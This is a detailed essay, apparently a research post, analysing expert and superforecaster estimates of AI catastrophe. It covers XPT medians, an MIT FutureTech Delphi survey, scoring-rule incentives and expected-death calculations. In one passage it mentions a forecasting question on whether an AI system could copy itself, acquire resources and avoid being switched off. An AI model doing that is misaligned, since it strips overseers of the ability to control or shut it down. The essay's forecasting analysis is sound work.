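Both groups thought that if the event happened by 2050, there was an even chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. The yearly risk is then about 3.9% through 2035 and 4.0% from 2036 to 2050 for the experts, and about 4.5% and 5.2% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore seem to regard a smaller AI disaster as an almost constant danger that already exists. Their forecasts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, start much lower relative to their later level unless progress is rapid. How much these smaller events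 would add to the expected number of deaths depends on their size, which is hard to judge from the threshold of 50 deaths.

In 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, the small forecasting group whose early AGI dates are mentioned above, considered disasters between these two sizes. They estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The estimates were 10% for AI, 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic. The categories overlap, so a war fought with AI-designed weapons could count under both war and AI.

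Six forecasters answered the question about AI, giving estimates of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. The median would have been 13%. The ordinary average would have been 17%, almost twice Samotsvety's figure, because the estimates were so far apart.

The forecaster who gave 40% explained the figure with the same kind of calculation as the one for AGI above:

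0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

One commenter gives a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years. They put the chance that AI causes a million deaths in some year at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it. Almost a third of their total risk therefore comes from a future without superintelligence, mainly through misuse and wars in which AI plays a large part. Another commenter cites Metaculus forecasts of a 5% chance that AI kills 10% of humanity by 2100, with half of that risk falling before 2035. That would put roughly 2.5% within about a decade, far earlier than either XPT group put most of its risk.

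### Why MIT's figures are so high

The most alarming near-term numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by FutureTech, a research group at MIT. The study surveyed 272 people in 37 countries with experience in AI research, policy or risk management. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

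MIT FutureTech ran surveys in September 2025 that divided the dangers of AI into 24 categories, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Participants rated only the categories they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to September 2030.

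Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The participants gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of causing such harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, the concentration of power at 18.0%, and competition between AI developers or states at 16.6%. If organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competition, but no category fell below 5%.

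| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | late 2022 to 2030 | 0.01% |
| XPT AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | late 2022 to 2030 | 0.35% |
| Panel experts, slow or rapid progress | AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity | mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% or 1% |
| Samotsvety | AI kills more than a million people in one year | ten years from 2024 | 10% |
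| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | September 2025 to September 2030 | 21.5% |
| Panel experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | mid-2026 to 2035 | about 31% |

Most of the difference from the XPT comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that their threshold of a million deaths is far lower than the XPT's 800 million, which makes the two sets of figures hard to compare. The financial threshold probably matters even more. According to the panel summary, the FBI recorded almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so five years at that rate would total almost $105 billion. Participants who added up losses over the whole period could have reached the financial threshold without imagining any single disaster, as long as they attributed enough of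 the crime to AI.

The definition doesn't explain all of the difference, however. The panel's question about smaller disasters used the same $100 billion threshold as MIT's and a much lower death toll, so its event should be more likely, except that MIT's definition also includes harms that can't be counted in deaths or money. The panel experts' yearly risk of about 3.9% compounds to 18% over five years, but MIT's participants gave a higher figure to dangerous capabilities alone. Damage to democracy or other institutions may account for some of the excess, particularly in categories such as the concentration of power. The panel also asked about a single event, while MIT's participants could count harm that builds up gradually.

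Several features of the MIT study would also push its estimates up. It reports averages, which a few very worried people can raise well above the median, as in the Samotsvety answers. Its participants rated the dangers they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own field. They add that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that their participants were specialists without a record of accurate forecasting.

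The scale may have raised the smallest estimates. Someone who has to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few points in each, even when one should get almost none. This could help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% in every category, even with precautions. The categories in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. It is hard to see how either could kill a million people within five years, although a participant might have had another kind of harm in mind. Participants who gave 5% on this scale may have meant little more than "unlikely".

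The 24 estimates can't be added up into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. The same event, such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, could count in several of them. If 18 categories each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from their results.

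The study is more useful for comparing dangers. Its participants expected precautions to cut the risk from misaligned AI from about 17% to 9%, and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. Even in these comparisons, a large cut may partly reflect a high starting risk. The study provides almost no evidence on the XPT's question, because a forecaster could put the chance of a million deaths at 20% and the chance of 800 million at 0.01% without contradiction.

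### What would follow from faster AI research

Several of these forecasts depend on whether AI will suddenly speed up its own development. In August 2025, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey on this question, run with FRI. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress took part, along with ten superforecasters. The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

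The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the effects of bigger training runs and better algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute grows fourfold. FRI and METR asked how likely effective compute was to grow by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of this threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

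When respondents then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. The forecasts would hardly have changed if the AI systems had only beaten people at research tasks lasting a day, because many respondents already expected that by 2027.

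The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR and FRI asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%. When asked to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' forecasts remained very low.

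The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform the use of energy. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes quickly, citing physical and technical obstacles and human intervention. XPT participants gave some of the same arguments in 2022 for expecting few deaths.

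FRI had found a similar divide in 2023, when it brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical ones gave it 0.12%.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also experimented with a method called conditional trees, which uses interviews with specialists to find near-term questions that bear on a distant risk. A question is useful if its answer isn't already almost certain and would change a forecast by a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2%, and would raise her estimate to 11% if some event happened by 2030 and lower it to 1% if it didn't. She must then think the event has a 10% chance of happening, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. Her estimate would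 probably fall by only one percentage point, but there is a 10% chance that it would rise by nine. A question that would move her estimate only to 2.1% or 1.9% would be of little use.

By this standard, whether AI will overtake people at the month-long research projects in the METR pilot is a good question about how fast AI will improve. It nearly settled the groups' disagreement over acceleration, and anyone can check the answer within a few years. It is a poor question about catastrophe, because the two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences even when both assumed that AI had accelerated.

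## How far the differences between dates can be trusted

A yearly risk comes from comparing forecasts for two dates, so it is reliable only if people answered both questions in the same way. XPT participants had reasons to answer them differently. FRI could reward them for accuracy about 2030 but not about 2100, and many of the figures for 2030 were so small that a change in wording might have altered them a lot. These effects probably didn't create the rise in risk after 2030, but they make its exact size uncertain. On questions that have resolved since 2022, participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. That is a reason to raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2030, but it is little evidence about how dangerous AGI would be.

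### Rewards for forecasts of 2030 and 2100

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI held part of its grant in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. FRI used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance should expect a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 50%.

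Such a rule gives people almost no incentive to report their true beliefs when the probabilities are tiny. Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of a true belief p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. If someone believes the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.01% but reports 0.35%, she adds 0.0034², or about 0.00001, to her expected penalty. If a full penalty of 1 cost her $1,000, she would expect to lose about one cent. A logarithmic rule, which has a heavy penalty when something happens that was given a very low probability, would cost her about $3 at the same stakes. Even where FRI could check a forecast against events, then, people had little financial reason to choose carefully between the two groups' figures for 2030.

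For later dates, FRI could not base payments on outcomes. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for distant ones. A few months earlier, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed a way round the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two independent groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes, and the organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in. If the other group's median is 4%, someone who predicted 5% has a squared error of 1, and someone who predicted 10% has a squared error of 36.

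The method should produce honest estimates if everyone expects the others to study the question carefully and reach about the same answer. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could write 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these could become the common answer, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

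Reciprocal scoring therefore depends on careful people reaching similar forecasts, and on AI risk they didn't. The paper warns that a forecaster who expects the other group to be biased will report what she thinks they will say instead of what she believes, and that she may leave out information she doesn't expect them to have. It recommends recruiting people with good records and using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help if its members read the article and dismiss it. An AI expert who thought the superforecasters complacent could earn money only by predicting their answer.

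FRI dealt with this by asking for three numbers on each long-run question: the participant's own forecast, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. Suppose a participant puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and predicts 3% for the superforecasters and 8% for the AI experts. The actual medians were 2.13% and 12%, so her predictions are off by 0.87 and 4 percentage points. She is paid according to these errors, and her own 10% forecast doesn't affect what she earns.

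According to Karger, the published medians are mostly these unpaid personal forecasts. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger says that only people's predictions about one another were. The XPT's curve of risk over time therefore combines two kinds of forecast. Participants could expect FRI to compare their forecasts for 2030 with what happened. Their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were unrewarded opinions that nobody would check for decades.

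There is some evidence that incentives matter. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 1,500 members of the public forecast events that would soon be settled. The researchers paid 500 of them for accuracy, paid another 500 for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say, and asked the rest only for their opinion. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. This is good evidence that the second method, reciprocal scoring, works on short-run questions, because superforecasters are known to be accurate on them. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are accurate about 2100. The experiment also gives a reason to trust unpaid forecasts less, though XPT participants spent far more time on their answers than people in an online survey, and many cared about the subject.

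In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The superforecasters' forecasts converged on recommendations that the researchers considered sound in hindsight. In the XPT, months of discussion brought superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI risk only slightly closer.

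### The people who best predicted others

FRI ranked participants by how well they predicted other people's forecasts and looked separately at the top fifth of each group. The table adds the yearly risks that follow from their medians.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly to 2030 | Yearly 2031–2050 | Yearly 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
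| Superforecasters, top fifth (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.023% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, all (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI experts, top fifth (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0037% | 0.024% | 0.051% |

The best predictors gave lower figures than the rest of their group at every date. The difference was especially large among the AI experts, where the top fifth put the risk by 2050 at a tenth of the whole group's figure. The top fifth also put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

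The yearly risk still rises after 2030 in all four rows, but among the top scorers it no longer peaks between 2031 and 2050. After 2050 it rises slightly for the top superforecasters and doubles for the top AI experts. A small change in one median could also remove the peak, so it is one of the least secure features of the XPT results.

The top scorers in the two groups also nearly agreed about 2050 (0.46% and 0.5%), but the experts among them put the risk by 2030 thirty times higher than the superforecasters did. This pattern is not very reliable, because the median of five people is one person's answer. If that person had rounded 0.03% down to 0.01%, the factor would have been ten.

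Hadshar thinks it plausible that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate in general, which would justify giving more weight to the lower forecasts. Some evidence links this skill, known as reciprocal scoring, to accuracy on short-range questions, but there is none for questions about 2050 or 2100. FRI also warned that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may already have known each other's views.

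The ranking may also favour low forecasts for a reason unrelated to accuracy. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, so someone whose own view is near the superforecasters' median will predict that median well without trying, while someone who thinks AI very dangerous will guess too high. In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate how much long-range risk others would forecast. If the ranking worked this way, the top fifth of the AI experts are largely those who already agreed with the superforecasters, and their low figures are not independent support for the superforecasters' view.

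### Very small probabilities

The superforecasters' forecast for 2030 is 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000. Most people would probably describe both that and 0.1%, one chance in 1,000, as "almost certainly not". But if the forecast had been 0.1%, the yearly risk of catastrophe would roughly triple after 2030 instead of rising thirtyfold.

Testing whether anyone can tell such numbers apart is very hard. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that if researchers ask about events with a one-in-a-billion chance, none of them will happen, and nobody will learn whether the person who said 1% or the person who said one in a million was right. The problem remains at much higher probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.01% to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true chance is 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, which would make her forecasts look right. If 0.01% were correct,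 the chance of no events would be 90%, so seeing none would favour her figure by only about 2.5 to 1. Separating the two figures clearly would take about 3,000 events, where the chance that none happens is 5% if the true figure is 0.1% and 74% if it is 0.01%.

A survey of the public suggests that forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is asked. FRI recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them about the same risks as in the XPT. Their median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from all causes, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. FRI then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events whose chances are known, and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median fell to one in 30 million for extinction from AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause,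 each more than half a million times lower than before.

The survey changed the examples and the format together, so either could explain the difference in answers. People mostly see percentages in elections and weather reports, where they range from about 5% to 95%, and see odds in lotteries. Someone thinking in percentages may therefore treat 1 or 2% as the smallest sensible answer. The examples could also have lowered the answers. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, it found that several people had been choosing the lowest number on offer, whatever it was. For them, both 2% and one in 30 million may have meant "very unlikely". Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people percentages with rare examples and others odds with common ones, such as one in two for a coin toss or one in 100 for dying in a car accident.

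Karger thought that very intelligent people could make the same mistake. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at about 15%.

By September 2024, FRI had not repeated the survey with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The XPT offers some support for this. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million, so they didn't treat 1% as the lowest possible answer, and the two groups gave almost identical tiny figures for extinction from natural causes. But for natural causes they had records of asteroid impacts and eruptions to work from, and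 no similar record exists for AI. An effect smaller than a factor of half a million could also still be very large.

If the percentage format made every forecast ten times too high, the yearly risks would also be too high, but they would rise and fall in the same way. The pattern would change only if the format distorted some forecasts more than others. It probably inflates the smallest numbers most, because they are furthest from the numbers people use every day. If so, the forecasts for 2030 are too high compared with those for 2050 and 2100, and participants expected an even steeper rise than their answers imply. The 2030 forecasts could instead be too low if some participants wrote 0.01% to mean practically zero, without considering whether 0.1% was more accurate.

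One of Karger's own criticisms of the XPT is that FRI asked for probabilities in the usual way. He told Rodriguez and Harris about later work, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on better ways of asking. The researchers test different methods on unlikely events whose chances are known, such as a person being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, to see which gives the most accurate answers. After a few hundred participants, some methods were more accurate than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the result would hold up.

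He tried one such method on Rodriguez during the interview. She guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The real figure is around one in 50,000. The example raised her estimate more than tenfold and made it much more accurate, whereas in the public survey, estimates were far lower when examples were given. A single guess proves little, but it shows that comparisons with known risks don't always lower estimates.

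Karger hopes to work up from such cases to harder ones, like the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where old records are still useful, but less so. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the XPT's resolved questions, written after July 2025, still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Anchoring and impossible answers

The briefing material that FRI gave participants on AI risk included seven earlier estimates: 5%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. One reader noticed that four of the seven were 5% and suspected that the AI experts had anchored on that figure, meaning that they started from it and didn't move far enough away. The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 6% before the discussions and 3% at the end.

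The AI experts may also have given such figures because they already agreed with the people who made the estimates. Several of the estimates came from the effective altruism movement, and many XPT experts had some connection with it. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had used Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, with their own numbers. The superforecasters saw the same list and finished at 0.38%, less than a tenth of the most common figure on it. The list may have raised their forecasts, but it clearly didn't determine them. FRI could have measured the effect by withholding the estimates from a random half of the participants.

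The earlier estimates were for 2070 or later, so any anchoring on them would mainly have raised the forecasts for 2100. This would also have raised the estimated risk for the second half of the century, which is the 2100 forecast minus the 2050 forecast.

The participant who remembered forecasts that were higher for 2030 than for 2050 also recalled a forecaster who gave a number below 100 when asked how many humans would ever live in the future. Someone from another team had seen equally baffling answers and suspected that FRI had not been strict in choosing superforecasters. A third participant believed that FRI had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and said that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. Others had better experiences, especially in the later stages. Karger, who followed the conversations as an administrator, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were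 of very high quality and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

FRI guards against careless answers mainly by using the median. Suppose one superforecaster reversed two answers, giving 2% by 2030 and 0.1% by 2050. In the right order, the same numbers would still have put him above the group's median for 2030, but would have moved him from below the median for 2050 to above it. In general, a reversed pair can only raise the median for the earlier date or lower the median for the later one. Reversed answers therefore make the rise in risk after 2030 look smaller, and can't have created it.

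A few such answers among 88 superforecasters would shift a median by a few places in the ranking. They could matter more among 30 AI experts, and a single one could determine the result in a subgroup of five. One participant hoped that FRI had removed them. The individual forecasts are available, so anyone can count them.

### Why worried participants were more extreme about distant dates

The 2025 journal paper by Karger and colleagues offers a psychological explanation for part of the pattern over time. It suggests that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and they may have felt freer to do this for later dates, when they had less risk of being embarrassed by the result. Someone who gives a disaster a 20% chance of happening within two years will soon look foolish if nothing happens, but nobody will confront her about a forecast for 2100.

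On this account, the people most worried about AI should give unusual forecasts for distant dates and ordinary ones for near dates, and the paper found this pattern. If this is the whole explanation, much of the risk that these participants assigned to the decades after 2030 comes from the lack of any check on their answers. Even by their own judgment, the yearly risk would then be flatter over time than their forecasts suggest.

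But the same pattern would appear if they gave their honest opinion and expected AGI to arrive after 2030. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come around 2040 and may well be disastrous should give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2050, whether or not she worries about embarrassment. The medians fit this explanation well, since the expected arrival of AGI accounts for most of the rise in both groups' forecasts between 2030 and 2050. This support is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody can check the AGI forecasts for 2050 and 2100 for decades either, and a person who exaggerates the distant danger might also exaggerate the chance of AGI.

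The paper's other finding, that these participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, doesn't settle the matter either. An honest pessimist who assumed others shared her views would make the same mistake as a forecaster who was careless because nobody was checking.

Comparing worried participants who expect AGI at different times would help tell the explanations apart. If their forecasts reflect their honest views about timing, those who expect AGI before 2030 should give high figures for 2030 too, even though events will soon prove them right or wrong. If fear of embarrassment keeps short-range forecasts moderate, worried participants should give low figures for 2030 regardless of when they expect AGI.

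Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe could serve as a check. Nuclear war requires no new technology, so an XPT participant's estimate of the yearly risk should be similar before and after 2030. If the people most worried about AI also gave a much higher yearly nuclear risk for distant dates, that would favour the psychological explanation. FRI could also ask the same people about 2040 every few years. Forecasts inflated by distance should drift down as 2040 approaches, while sound forecasts should change only with the news.

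It would be even more useful to ask about warning signs that could appear soon. Someone who expects dangerous AGI in the 2030s should give a fairly high chance that some of these signs will appear by 2030, and so run a real risk of being wrong. Most of the XPT's short-run AI questions were about topics such as benchmark scores and training costs. The most and least worried thirds of participants gave similar answers to these, which fits both explanations.

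FRI looked for better questions in its 2023 project with worried and sceptical participants. According to Rodriguez and Harris, one of the most informative was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%. But even the best questions were expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups. If people's views of the distant future depend so little on what they will learn by 2030, near-term feedback will do little to test those views, whatever their reasons for holding them.

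The same project found that people sceptical of AI danger also worry about distant dates. When FRI asked about the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100, and broadened the definition to include the loss of half the population together with a large fall in human wellbeing, the sceptics' forecast rose from 0.12% to 30% and the worried group's from 20% to 40%. If the two definitions were equivalent, the implied yearly risk after 2100 would be about 0.04% for the sceptics, roughly 25 times their yearly risk before 2100, and 0.03% for the worried group. The sceptics may really expect the danger to come later, or both groups may give bolder answers about times nobody alive will see. A theory that applies only to people worried about AI can't explain the sceptics' increase.

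### The questions that have resolved

Of the tournament's 172 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 whose answers were known by mid-2025. These covered AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

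| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The four results are far from independent, because AI progressing faster than expected would produce all of them. If they were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but their real weight may be nearer to that of a single result.

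The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on other subjects. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

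Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. FRI thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions give little information about who would foresee an abrupt change such as an AI catastrophe.

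FRI also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because people who disagreed about the long run had mostly agreed about the next few years. Neither the superforecasters, with their low estimates, nor the AI experts, with their high ones, can therefore cite their record in this tournament as support.

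The surprise about AI progress matters for the 2030 risk figures mainly because it makes it reasonable to raise the chance of AGI by 2030, which the superforecasters put at 1%. If their estimate of the chance of catastrophe given AGI, also about 1%, stayed the same, a 9% chance of AGI would make the risk of catastrophe by 2030 about 0.09%, as calculated earlier, and a 25% chance would make it 0.25%. Even the higher figure is below the AI experts' 0.35%. The original 0.01% looks too low for anyone who takes the benchmark results seriously, but the results alone are no reason to expect a catastrophe by 2030.

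Rapid progress on benchmarks also doesn't show that AGI would be more dangerous than the superforecasters thought. Winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't give an AI access to laboratories, factories or weapons, and a catastrophe would require some of these. The climate questions are a small piece of evidence on the other side, because forecasters expected physical technology to spread much faster than it did. If AI also takes longer to reach the physical world than its test scores suggest, the early risk would be lower than the benchmark progress implies.

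The Olympiad result is relevant to how far small probabilities about AI can be trusted. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and an event with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. One such surprise may be bad luck, especially since other unlikely events didn't happen. But if superforecasters can be wrong by a large factor when they give an AI event a 2.3% chance, there is no good reason to think they can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%.

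More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that. Other questions cover the first publicly known advanced AI, the share of people in work or looking for work in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. They will show whether AI has begun to change the economy, which the two groups disagreed about more than they did about benchmarks.

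FRI will also check forecasts about nuclear weapons, climate, and public health emergencies. Both groups expected about two public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. FRI then plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view existential risk differently from those who forecast well one or two years ahead.

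## Expected deaths before transformative AI

Even with uncertain forecasts, governments and charities have to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. To do so, they need to estimate expected deaths, which are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The superforecasters' median for 2030 implies at least 80,000 expected deaths, and the AI experts' implies at least 2.8 million. Both figures leave out disasters that kill fewer than 800 million people, which could easily account for more expected deaths before 2030 than catastrophes do on the superforecasters' forecast. The forecast probabilities are also only an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe before transformative AI, because some of the risk by 2030 comes from futures in which it has already arrived.

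### From a probability to a number of deaths

The XPT's threshold for an AI catastrophe is about 800 million deaths. At that death toll, the superforecasters' median probability of 0.01% gives 80,000 expected deaths (0.0001 × 800 million). This is an average, not a prediction that 80,000 people will die. The median implies a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of no AI catastrophe and a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least 800 million people die.

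This calculation assumes that every catastrophe just reaches the threshold. Extinction would kill ten times as many people, so the XPT's extinction forecasts can improve the estimate. The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02% and the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction by then at 0.33%. Extinction contributes 0.0002 × 8 billion, or 1.6 million expected deaths, and smaller catastrophes contribute 0.0033 × 800 million, or 2.6 million. The total is 4.2 million instead of 2.8 million.

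| Expected deaths from AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 800 million deaths each time | 80,000 | 5.8 million | 17 million |
| Superforecasters, 8 billion deaths for extinction | 87,000 | 8.0 million | 44 million |
| AI experts, 800 million deaths each time | 2.8 million | 40 million | 96 million |
| AI experts, 8 billion deaths for extinction | 4.2 million | 119 million | 312 million |

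Extinction hardly changes the superforecasters' total expected deaths by 2030 but makes up more than two-thirds of the total by 2100. All the figures here assume a constant population of 8 billion. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* does the same calculation with projected populations. For the superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts, it gets 7.1 million deaths by 2050 and 22 million by 2100, compared with 5.8 million and 17 million here.

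Even the larger figures are minimums, because they are based on a catastrophe with survivors killing only a tenth of humanity, and it may kill far more. If such catastrophes killed a quarter of humanity on average, the superforecasters' total for 2030 would rise from 87,000 to about 206,000.

Dividing the increase in each period by its length gives a yearly average.

| Expected deaths per year | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
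|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 800 million deaths each time | 9,800 | 290,000 | 220,000 |
| Superforecasters, 8 billion deaths for extinction | 10,700 | 400,000 | 730,000 |
| AI experts, 800 million deaths each time | 340,000 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million |
| AI experts, 8 billion deaths for extinction | 520,000 | 5.7 million | 3.9 million |

The superforecasters' yearly risk of catastrophe is highest between 2031 and 2050, but if extinction deaths are counted in full, their forecasts imply the most expected deaths per year after 2050. For the AI experts, both measures are highest between 2031 and 2050.

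For comparison, a member of Samotsvety put the deaths in the war in Ukraine at about 200,000 over two years, or 100,000 a year. The annual figure is ten times the superforecasters' average up to 2030 and less than a third of the AI experts'. Another comment in the same document cites a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change by 2050, which is close to the superforecasters' lower figure for AI between 2031 and 2050.

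The 2026 panel's forecasts imply many more early deaths than the superforecasters' did in 2022. The median expert's 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 in the slow scenario implies at least 640,000 expected deaths, and the 1% chance in the rapid scenario implies at least 8 million. Over the remaining four and a half years, those totals average about 140,000 and 1.8 million a year.

### Medians and means

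The 80,000 figure is right for someone who believes the superforecasters' median, but someone who thinks each superforecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean of their probabilities instead.

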